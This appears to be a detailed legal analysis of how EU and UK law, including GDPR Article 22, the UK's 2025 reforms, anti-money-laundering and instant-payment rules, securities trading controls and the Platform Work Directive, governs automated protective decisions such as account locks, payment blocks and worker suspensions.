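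A law that authorises automated decisions must also meet certain conditions. In SCHUFA, the German court had serious doubts about a German statute because it regulated the use of credit scores but not their calculation. The CJEU added that such laws must require sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and at least a right to human intervention and to challenge the decision. Legislators can therefore allow a machine to act first, provided that the person affected can have the decision reviewed afterwards on request.

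For most commercial services, the contract exception is the most useful. The Working Party reads "necessary" strictly, so a decision doesn't qualify if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists. If asking for a code from the customer's phone would stop a thief just as well, locking the whole account probably isn't necessary. It accepts in its guidelines that volume can make human involvement impractical, and gives the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of job applications. The same logic should apply to speed, because a reviewer who can only respond after the money has gone isn't an effective alternative.

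Explicit consent suits hazards that people can foresee. A customer can agree in advance that the bank may freeze the account if it detects a theft. An unconscious patient can't consent, and employees' consent is doubtful because they often can't freely refuse their employer.

Recital 71 says that automated decisions of this kind "should not concern a child". The Working Party doesn't consider this an absolute ban and says such a decision might be necessary, for example, to protect a child's welfare, though one of the ordinary exceptions still has to apply.

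Under Article 22(4), an organisation that relies on an exception to automate a decision using health data also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 9, the GDPR's general rule on special category data, also allows processing to protect the life of somebody who can't consent or to provide medical care, but Article 22(4) includes neither ground. A hospital may therefore read an unconscious patient's records, but it needs a suitable law before it may let a machine use them to decide alone how soon the patient sees a doctor.

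### Six protective actions

The following answers for typical cases are inferences from the text of Article 22, the SCHUFA judgment and the Working Party's guidelines, none of which covers these exact situations.

| Protective action | Does Article 22 block it? | Reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a machine | No | The stop usually uses no personal data and has no serious effect on a particular person | Very low |
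| Monitoring that only raises an alert | Usually not | A person decides what to do about the alert | Low for equipment; moderate for scores on named people that staff nearly always follow |
| Locking an account after a suspected takeover | Probably not | A short lock may not be serious enough, and otherwise the contract exception probably applies | Moderate |
| Locking out an employee | Not if it only cuts access briefly; possibly if it stops work or pay | Losing work is a serious effect, and the employer must show that an automatic lockout is necessary | High |
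| Refusing a payment | Usually not | Many refusals are minor, and the contract or a law may permit the others | Moderate |
| Ranking emergency patients | Yes, if the machine alone sets the order and no suitable law or consent applies | The order affects access to care and depends on health data | Low about the effect; high about which national laws would suffice |

How much an account lock affects a customer depends on how easily the customer can get it lifted. A lock that lasts until the customer confirms a code is a minor inconvenience for most people. The same lock is much more serious if the customer has lost the phone and the help desk takes two weeks. Under the contract exception, the bank can lock the account at once but needs staff to review locks when customers ask.

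The employee case is more doubtful because a lockout can mean disconnecting a device or suspending a person. If a laptop starts sending stolen files to an unknown server, cutting it off from the network protects the company, and its user can keep working on another device. Suspending the user as a suspected thief may stop their pay and damage their reputation. The employment contract may give the employer an exception for either action, but the suspension is much harder to justify as necessary, because disconnecting the laptop already stops the leak and a manager can decide about the person the next day.

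The effect of refusing a payment also varies. It is slight if a shop's terminal rejects a €30 purchase and the customer has another card, but a buyer may lose a house if the bank rejects the final payment. A bank could reduce the legal risk by treating these cases differently, for instance by holding large payments for a quick human check instead of refusing them. Anti-money-laundering rules add further requirements.

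A nurse could set the order of emergency patients with the software's help, which takes the decision outside the ban if the nurse has time to examine patients and change the ranking. This doesn't work when forty people arrive at once and the nurse can only follow the list. The software also can't be limited to favourable decisions, because moving one patient up the queue moves others down. Some of the delay from involving a nurse would have happened anyway, because a nurse has to see the patients.

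### What the ban stops and what caution may stop

Article 22's outright prohibition is fairly narrow. It stops automated protective action that seriously affects people, often strangers, when the organisation has no suitable contract with them, no explicit consent from them and no law to rely on. For example, a pharmacy might use face recognition to keep its doors shut when a suspected thief approaches. Without a specific law, this would probably be unlawful, because the system would use biometric data to exclude people who hadn't agreed to it. If a guard made the decision instead, Article 22 would not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still would.

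Blocking intruders from a computer network seldom affects them seriously, because they lose a connection to somebody else's server, not a job, a benefit or medical care. The network defences that must act fastest are therefore among those that Article 22 is least likely to apply to, unless they also shut out a legitimate user for long enough to do real damage.

Uncertainty about Article 22 could have a wider effect than the prohibition. The Working Party says an organisation that wants to make high-impact automated decisions from people's profiles, and has no exception, "should not proceed" or should increase human involvement until the process is no longer fully automated. A company that is unsure may follow the same advice even though its automatic block would have been lawful. The guidelines recommend that organisations in doubt carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented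 study of the risks. This may clarify the company's thinking, but it doesn't bind a regulator or a court.

The GDPR's fines may add to this caution. The maximum for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum for breaching the security duty in Article 32 is half that. A regulator can also apply the higher maximum to poor security if it finds a breach of the general security principle in Article 5. Even so, a company's lawyers would have little reason to consider an unlawful automated block less risky than poor security.

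The rulings and fines described here all concern organisations that automated decisions, not companies or hospitals that held back a safety system because of Article 22. We would expect this whether or not deterrence is common. The claim that the Article deters safety systems is therefore an inference from its unclear boundaries and large fines.

There is some reason to think the effect was once small. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the 1995 provision that preceded Article 22 as rarely enforced and easily circumvented, so companies had little reason to give up a useful system to comply with it. The fine against Uber may have changed that. Better evidence would come from companies that sell the same security product inside and outside the EU. If a product blocks attacks automatically in the United States but only sends alerts in the EU, and the company recorded Article 22 as the reason, researchers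 could compare losses in the two markets.

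## What changes when the ban becomes a permission with safeguards?

The UK and the EU can now be compared in a similar way. Both applied Article 22 of the GDPR until 5 February 2026, because the UK had kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU. The UK then replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit most solely automated decisions and let people challenge them afterwards. The EU is debating a smaller change.

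Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains the new UK articles on automated decision-making. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The change isn't retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old ban still governs decisions made before February.

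### What UK law now permits

Article 22A keeps the old tests almost unchanged. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. For a decision that meets both tests, an organisation previously needed a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent. It now generally needs only an ordinary lawful ground for using the data, plus safeguards.

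For ordinary data, replacing the ban with a permission with safeguards closes the two main safety gaps in the EU text. A company's legitimate interest in keeping intruders out, or the need to save somebody's life, can now justify an automatic block with serious effects.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for special category data. A machine may not take a significant decision alone if the decision rests "entirely or partly" on such data, unless the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest. A decision that relies on the public interest exception must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. Because the rule covers decisions based even "partly" on such data, a single biometric or health field in a large security model could bring the whole decision under it. Consent must cover all the personal data behind the decision. If a bank's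 model combines a face scan with location and purchase history, consent to the face scan alone isn't enough.

The ban on solely automated decisions also still applies when organisations rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", the legal ground that looks best suited to urgent protection. This new ground lets them use data for purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, without weighing the effect on the people concerned. Those purposes include responding to emergencies, preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company can often rely on ordinary legitimate interests instead, but it then has to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. It can do most of that weighing when it designs the system, so this needn't delay a block.

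### Review after the decision

Article 22C's safeguards require the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says the information must be about the particular case, such as which factors counted against the person. Repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough.

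Under the draft, an organisation must act on a request for review without undue delay and within a month, or within three months if the request is complex or the person has made several. In the earlier bank example, a two-hour hold cost a wrongly suspected customer €20, or €10 an hour. At that rate, a 30-day hold costs €7,200. If the harm from waiting is still €5,000, the alarm must have at least a 59 percent chance of being true to justify the 30-day hold, compared with 0.4 percent for the two-hour hold. For a 90-day hold, the threshold is about 81 percent. A bank could therefore meet the time limit and still run holds that do more harm than good.

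Ministers could shorten the wait. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State regulate "how and when" organisations must provide the safeguards, so a regulation could require organisations to review a frozen account within a day. The article also lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect. Critics of the reform fear that a government could use this power to weaken the protection without a new Act.

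### How the regulator reads the new rules

The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. According to one chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), a system that only applies a simple rule someone has set doesn't make its own decision. The ICO's example is a shop's system that rejects types of payment card the business has chosen not to accept. By the same logic, the articles probably don't apply to a system that locks an account after five wrong passwords.

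The ICO also says that freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud "can be a significant decision". The freeze is still solely automated if a person reviews it five minutes later, because human involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision. Checking a random sample of decisions doesn't count as human involvement either. An interim hold with serious effects is therefore still solely automated, but UK law now usually permits it if the safeguards are in place.

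A permission with safeguards changes what a cautious lawyer would advise. In the EU, a company unsure whether the ban applies may drop its automatic block or delay it until a person approves it. In the UK, the ICO tells organisations that can't reliably separate serious cases from minor ones to apply the safeguards to all of them, so a cautious company can keep the block and pay for more reviewers.

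The guidance on automated decisions was apparently still a draft in November, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists it among "forthcoming" products. A new Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations described in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

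### Police and intelligence services

Law enforcement bodies have similar rules in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended by the 2025 Act. These rules cover only decisions that adversely affect the person, and they normally require the same four safeguards.

Section 50C(3) lifts all four safeguards only if this is necessary for a listed reason, such as preventing crime, protecting public security or protecting other people's rights. The police must also ensure that "the controller reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable", with "meaningful human involvement in the reconsideration of the decision".

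Police can therefore act at once without warning a suspect, but a person must review every decision taken under the exemption, whether or not anyone asks. The ordinary UK rules require review only on request, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know about the decision. This exemption resembles an interim hold more than any other provision in the two reforms.

It is still weaker than a hold with a fixed expiry, because the section sets no deadline in hours and doesn't cancel the original decision if nobody reconsiders it. The four safeguards would then apply again, but a suspect whom the police haven't informed could hardly use them. The exemption also leaves in place section 50B, which bars solely automated decisions based on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision.

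The intelligence services have a looser test. The restrictions on them apply only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A system that gives an officer ten seconds to object and then acts might fall outside the restrictions, even if the officer never looks at the case. If an ordinary company used the same system, the ICO's draft would treat the decision as solely automated.

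### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws, in November 2025. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a permission, but a much narrower one than the UK's. A machine could have taken a significant decision alone only on the three existing grounds of contract, authorising law and explicit consent. A company's security interests and the protection of life still wouldn't have counted as grounds.

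The Commission's more practical change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would have removed an argument that customers can use against automatic locks.

In April 2026 the Council presidency, the member state chairing the governments' negotiations, proposed a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the text, says the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", as several member states had demanded. The presidency also took account of a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor when preparing the wider package.

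Under recital 38 of the compromise, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it isn't the only way to reach the decision. A bank wouldn't lose the exception just because an analyst could have examined the login. But the recital covers only whether a person could have decided, so a customer could still argue that a less intrusive automatic step, such as asking for a code, would have stopped the thief. A recital is also weaker than a change to the article itself.

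A later draft dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would make it easier to use biometric data to verify people's identities. That change alone wouldn't let a machine lock somebody out after a failed face scan if the lockout has serious effects, because the stricter conditions in the current Article 22(4) would still apply.

On 21 October the Council of the EU agreed its position for negotiations with the European Parliament. The wording on Article 22 may differ from the April compromise, and the existing article applies until the two institutions adopt a final text.

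### The case for and against permission

techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, supported the UK reform on the ground that most automated decisions carry little risk. Its examples are personalising a service, speeding up logins and making a first check of credit eligibility. This is a weak argument against the old prohibition, because personalisation and faster logins seldom have serious effects and so were rarely covered by it. It is a better argument about uncertainty, if companies avoided lawful uses because they couldn't tell where the prohibition began.

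ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that about half of the organisations using automated decision-making in 2024 named a lack of regulatory clarity as a challenge. It also cites a survey in which 34 percent of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance among the main barriers to adopting AI. Neither figure shows that a company gave up a safety system because of Article 22, and companies that find the rules unclear may still deploy their products.

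European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, opposed the Digital Omnibus as a rollback of existing protections. This criticism applies more strongly to the UK reform, which goes further. A right to challenge a decision puts the burden on the person the machine has harmed, who must learn of the decision, understand it and find time to contest it. The ICO concedes in its assessment that people often don't know when an organisation has used automated decision-making.

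A rule like Article 22B wouldn't have stopped Michigan's fraud system from making fraud findings without a human, because the system mainly compared earnings records, which aren't special category data. Under the UK model, claimants could have demanded a human review, but those who didn't might still have lost money. Other rules on evidence, fairness and accuracy would have had to prevent the mistakes.

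The objection is weaker for short security holds. A customer will usually notice a two-hour account lock, and a quick review can undo most of the damage. A permission that also covers lasting fraud findings is broader than urgent protection requires.

### Which protective actions become easier

The following comparison is an inference from the UK articles and the presidency's April explanation. It assumes that each action except the valve affects somebody seriously enough to count.

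| Protective action | UK since February 2026 | EU under the April compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a gas valve | No change, because the old ban didn't apply | No change |
| Locking a customer's account over unusual behaviour | Easier, because the bank needn't rely on the contract exception | Slightly easier, because the bank needn't show that only a machine could decide |
| Suspending a worker suspected of stealing data | Easier under data protection law, though employment law still applies | Slightly easier if the suspension is necessary for the employment contract |
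| Blocking a stranger because of a vendor's risk score | Easier if the company's interests outweigh the stranger's | No change without consent or an authorising law |
| Locking an account after a failed face scan | Little change, because of the rule on special category data | No change |
| Ranking emergency patients by health data | Little change, for the same reason | No change |

The largest difference is for companies that, like the Austrian credit agency KSV1870, have neither a contract with the person they assess nor that person's consent. A UK security vendor in this position can now rely on its legitimate interests to make automated decisions, provided it doesn't use special category data and offers the four safeguards.

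### Effects so far

The ICO's impact assessment gives a baseline and some forecasts but does not measure the reform's effect. In 2024, under the old article, 1 percent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. Among large businesses, the figure was 10 percent. In financial services, only 2 percent of such uses were fully autonomous. Use may have been low because the ban deterred companies, or because companies wanted a person involved for their own reasons.

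The government expected the Act to save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice on deploying AI. That is about £107 a year for each of the 44,000 businesses that the ICO estimates use automated decision-making, slightly less than the £111 that the ICO expects each organisation to spend on reading the new guidance once. The forecast puts no value on thefts that faster blocks might prevent, or on losses to customers whom those blocks wrongly shut out.

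## Can a bank or an exchange stop a transaction without a person?

In the EU and the UK, a bank's software can generally stop a single suspicious payment without a person. From July 2027, however, EU anti-money-laundering law will require a person to take part when a bank closes a customer's account. Securities law, by contrast, requires brokers to reject some orders automatically.

### Closing an account and blocking a payment

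Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) applies from 10 July 2027 to banks and other firms that money launderers might use. It lets these firms make decisions with automated systems, including AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to start, refuse or end a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

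This list doesn't include blocking one payment by an existing customer. It includes refusing an occasional transaction, but that term covers only transactions outside a business relationship, according to AMLA's *Article 1 Definitions* (2026), a draft from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. A business relationship has "an element of repetition or duration", according to the definition reproduced in the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), so a current account clearly qualifies. A person must therefore take part if a bank refuses to change a large sum of cash for a tourist without an account, but software alone can refuse an account holder's suspicious transfer as far as Article 76(5) is concerned.

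The line is less clear when software blocks every payment a customer makes. After a few weeks, the bank has in practice ended its relationship with the customer, and a court might well require human intervention. The article doesn't set a number of days or blocked payments at which that happens.

The mandate also covers some decisions that only add protection. Software that notices a strange pattern in a customer's transactions can block the payment, but it apparently can't place the customer under closer watch without a person, because checks on a customer include continuous monitoring of their transactions. This probably does little harm as long as the software can block each suspicious payment. It would do more harm in a slow laundering scheme where no single payment looks suspicious enough to block.

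Article 76(5) doesn't specify whether the person must act before the decision takes effect. Under the GDPR, people can obtain "human intervention" after an automated decision. But Article 76(5) separately gives customers the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision, so the intervention it requires must be more than a review on request. It could mean a person's approval beforehand or a person's review of every case afterwards. Prior approval seems the safer reading for a bank that wants to close an account, since the intervention is meant "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision.

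### Ten seconds for an instant transfer

Banks used to process transfers in batches at set times, which left hours for somebody to examine a doubtful one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks that offer ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too, at any hour. The money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, and the sender's bank must restore the sender's balance if it doesn't receive confirmation, according to Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024). The ten seconds normally start when the sender's bank receives the order, according to Bird & Bird's *DG FISMA provides clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation*.

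EU legislators have already had to deal with one conflict between this deadline and human review. Banks used to compare the sender and recipient of each transfer with lists of people under EU sanctions. According to Recital 25 of the 2024 regulation, the software flagged a very large number of transfers, most of them falsely, and banks rejected the transfers because nobody could check them in time. The regulation now requires banks to stop screening each instant transfer against those lists and instead screen their customers at least once a day, so that people have time to review the flags.

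That solution doesn't work for fraud, because the payment itself is often what looks suspicious. Suppose that late on a Saturday a caller posing as a bank employee persuades a customer to send €4,800 to an account opened the week before. The table shows what would happen to this transfer under the anti-money-laundering regulation and the planned EU Payment Services Regulation, described below. The times before the ten-second limit are invented.

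| Time | What happens | Must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The sender's bank checks whether the recipient's name matches the account | No |
| 0 seconds | The sender's bank receives the order | No |
| 1 second | Its software compares the payment with the customer's usual behaviour and known frauds | No |
| 2 seconds | The software finds good reasons to suspect fraud and suspends the payment | No, but the bank must protect the customer's rights |
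| 3 seconds | The software refuses the payment, restores the balance and notifies the customer | No |
| 4 seconds, if the sender's bank found nothing | The recipient's bank runs its own check and may send the money back | No |
| 10 seconds | The time limit for completing or refusing the transfer expires | No |
| After the weekend | A compliance officer reports the suspicion to the authorities | Yes |
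| Later | The recipient's bank decides whether to close the suspected thief's account | Yes, under Article 76(5) |

A reviewer who needed two minutes would take twelve times as long as a ten-second transfer. More elaborate checks would be harder still to fit in. Stakeholders quoted by the EBA, the EU's banking regulator, argued that depositaries, which safeguard the assets of investment funds, couldn't carry out their oversight in ten seconds. They had an interest in saying so, because they wanted an exemption, but a person probably couldn't do such work in that time.

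### Where the rules are unclear or conflict

Under Article 71 of the anti-money-laundering regulation, a bank that knows or suspects that a transaction involves criminal money must hold the transaction until it has reported the suspicion. It may then proceed unless the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives such reports, instructs it otherwise within three working days. A compliance officer has to send the report, but only after the automatic stop.

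It is less clear what counts as the bank's suspicion. If a high score from the software is enough, the duty to hold the payment arises within a second or two, but if a person has to examine the case first, it arises long after an instant transfer has gone through. The payment text agreed by negotiators and published by the Council of the EU (2026) makes it easier to argue that a score is enough. Its recital 86b applies the duty when the bank has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a crime, and software can supply those grounds before anyone looks at the case.

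The recipient's bank has to choose between returning the money and holding it. Returning it is usually best for a fraud victim, but if the sender is a money launderer, it gives the money back to the criminal. BDO Malta's *FIAU issues guidance on AML/CFT obligations in the context of instant payments* explains that Maltese guidance allows the bank either to reject the transfer or to credit it within ten seconds and immediately block the funds until it has finished its checks. The second option holds the money temporarily and still meets the payment deadline. The planned EU payment rules require the bank to return the money when the evidence of fraud is "clear and incontrovertible", which could rule out a hold when the evidence is strongest.

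Article 73 of the anti-money-laundering regulation also forbids banks to tell a customer that they are assessing or reporting a suspicion. The payment rules would require banks to give specific reasons for a refusal unless other law prohibits it, and for an instant transfer the customer must receive those reasons within ten seconds. A message such as "criminals often ask people to move money to a safe account" may warn a victim without revealing an investigation, but the software has to choose the message before anyone knows whether the customer is the victim or the criminal.

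The rules on data may cause more trouble. Article 83 of the payment text lets a bank's fraud software use data about the customer's device and typical behaviour, as well as warnings from other banks. Article 76(5) limits automated decisions to data that the bank collected through its own customer checks and monitoring, which probably excludes other banks' warnings and may exclude data on how the customer types. The same alarm can concern both fraud and money laundering, because the proceeds of fraud are proceeds of crime. A bank that uses one model for both purposes would have to work out which rule applies, and might leave out useful data to be safe.

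Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, told AMLA that the agency's draft monitoring guidelines should ban automated crime detection, citing serious abuses in the Netherlands. A ban would prevent automated discrimination, but it would leave banks with no way to check instant transfers within the deadline.

### The planned EU duty to block payments

The Payment Services Regulation isn't yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so probably from late 2028. Article 76(5) will therefore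 apply more than a year before the new payment rules do.

Under Article 65 of the compromise text, the sender's bank must suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. If the bank fails to suspend it, the customer doesn't bear the loss unless they acted fraudulently, and the bank must prove that it followed the rules. Neither an unusual payment nor a mismatch between the recipient's name and account is enough by itself to justify suspicion.

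For an ordinary transfer, the bank must then try to contact the customer and decide by the end of the next business day. For an instant transfer, the bank has no such duty to contact the customer and decides based on its monitoring and any other information it has. Recital 86e gives the ten-second limit as the reason. A thief who can talk a victim into choosing an instant transfer can therefore avoid the phone call that might have stopped the theft.

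The text doesn't require a person to approve the refusal. Recital 86f permits solely automated refusals and suspensions if the bank takes suitable measures to protect the customer's rights. This resembles the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law, and it would give banks a firmer basis for automatic blocks than they have now. The bank must also tell the customer how to have a mistaken refusal corrected.

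The recipient's bank has a weaker duty. It may return a payment it has good reason to suspect, but it must do so only when the reasons are clear and incontrovertible. According to Recital 90a, legislators set this higher threshold to discourage banks from excluding customers merely because they seem risky.

The liability rules will probably still encourage false alarms. A bank bears the whole loss if it lets through a fraud it should have suspected, but if it wrongly refuses a payment, it has to explain itself and correct the mistake, which will usually cost it much less. The customer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, so a bank that only minimises its own losses will block more payments than it should.

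One provision protects customers without requiring the bank to judge whether anyone is a criminal. The Portugal Brief reports that customers can set a limit on their payments, and that if they raise it by app or phone, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default. Customers can shorten or turn off the delay, but that change also has to wait. A thief on the phone would have to keep the victim persuaded for hours, and the bank wouldn't need any reviewers.

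### The UK power to delay a payment

UK banks can hold a suspicious payment while somebody investigates, which EU banks cannot do with instant transfers. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, let the sender's bank delay a domestic sterling payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the customer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police.

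The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. By then it must also tell the customer about the delay and what it needs from them, unless another law prevents this. It is liable for any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay. The regulations don't require a person to start the hold, so software can stop the payment in a second and leave the investigation to staff.

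The deadline makes this an interim hold, but four business days is a long time for an innocent customer. At the €10 an hour used in the earlier bank example, four days cost €960. Holding a payment that long to prevent a possible €5,000 theft is then worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 16 percent chance of being true. Most delays can be much shorter, because a customer who answers the phone may settle the question in minutes. If an urgent payment arrives four days late, the bank's liability for interest and charges might not cover the customer's loss.

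### Fraud losses and wrongly blocked payments

In a joint report in December 2025, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank said that payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. They also found that customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, largely because criminals had tricked them into making the payments themselves. Automatic blocks could prevent some of these losses, but the figures don't show how many frauds a faster block would have stopped.

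The same report put fraud at about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments, or €2 in every €100,000. Because fraud is so rare, even accurate software may stop mostly legitimate payments, as in the earlier example of login attacks. For every €100,000 in payments, software that stopped 80 percent of the fraudulent money and 0.1 percent of the legitimate money (invented rates) would stop €1.60 of fraud and about €100 of legitimate payments. About 98 percent of the money it stopped would be legitimate.

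Official figures on wrongly blocked payments are much scarcer. Recital 25 of the instant payments regulation describes false matches as "the large majority" of the transfers flagged under the old sanctions screening, but doesn't give a rate. The recital also concerns name matching, which may be more or less accurate than fraud detection.

The new payment rules would only partly fill this gap. Article 82 would make banks report their fraud figures and the refunds they refuse at least once a year, but it doesn't expressly require them to count the legitimate payments they stop. Regulators would then have detailed data on the fraud that banks missed, but little idea how many honest customers had been unable to make payments such as rent.

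### Automatic limits in securities trading

US law requires some stops to be automatic. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject orders that would exceed the broker's preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders.

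Under the rule, people still choose the limits and regularly review the controls, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Somebody is therefore accountable, even though no order waits for a person's approval. If the controls wrongly reject an order, a professional firm usually loses only that trade.

The EU's 2017 technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, combines automatic stops with manual ones. Trading firms must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. The function doesn't have to trigger automatically, so a firm can let its staff decide when to use it. The firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem to help staff notice it.

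Other controls in the standard operate without a person triggering them. Firms must automatically block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume. They must also count how often a trading strategy has run, and the system must switch itself off after a preset number of repetitions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This reverses prior approval, because a person has to approve the restart instead of the stop. A firm can still submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

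### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, the loss began after Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also disconnected Power Peg from the count of shares already traded, so it couldn't detect when an order was complete.

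Starting at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a "Power Peg disabled" error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending unwanted orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

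Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions sent no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a rate at which an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. The actual pace varied, but a working limit would very likely have prevented almost all of the loss.

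The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. No law had made Knight wait for a person. The firm relied on people where the law required an automatic control. Its loss suggests how much a firm can lose that way in a fast market, but not how often laws that require a human decision cause such losses.

A later case shows the difference between an automatic block and a warning that a person can dismiss. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 findings. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading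 all the alerts in it.

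## Can a platform suspend a worker or report a user without a person?

Under EU law, an app's software may not suspend a driver by itself, even for an hour, although a bank's software can stop a suspicious payment without a person. Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website. It requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule also protects self-employed workers.

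### No exception for emergencies

The directive has no exception for emergencies, short holds or danger to customers, and its recitals make the rule broader. Recital 46 defines restricting an account so broadly that it includes any limit on how much someone can work through it, so pausing new jobs for ten minutes seems to count as a restriction. Under recital 48, a human should "always" take these decisions, in addition to the safeguards in the GDPR. A contract or authorising law that lifts the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions doesn't remove the directive's requirement for a human decision.

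Member states have little room to add their own exceptions. They may adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, and they may let unions and employers agree on different arrangements for health and safety or consultation, but not for Article 10. So a union and a delivery company that both wanted a ten-minute automatic hold couldn't create one by collective agreement.

National laws implementing the directive were due by 2 December 2026. All but four countries missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The four are apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) notes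 that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft by 1 December. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so in most of the EU Article 22 of the GDPR is still the main limit on automatic suspensions.

### A driver reported for assault

Suppose a passenger reports through the app at 2:00 a.m. that her driver has assaulted her. The driver's next pickup is at 2:10. The platform's software can alert staff, connect the passenger to emergency services and collect the trip record, but under the directive it can't stop the driver from taking the next job.

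The rule adds no risk for the next passenger if an employee on duty reads the report and suspends the account within four minutes. But if nobody is on duty until 8:00, six hours later, and the driver picks up a passenger every half-hour, twelve more people get into the car before anyone can suspend the account.

Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes just over four full-time employees. A large ride-hailing company can easily pay for that, but a small courier app may not be able to. Article 10(2) of the directive requires enough competent staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects, but it doesn't require anyone to be available at night. A platform could therefore comply and still let a dangerous driver keep working until staff return in the morning.

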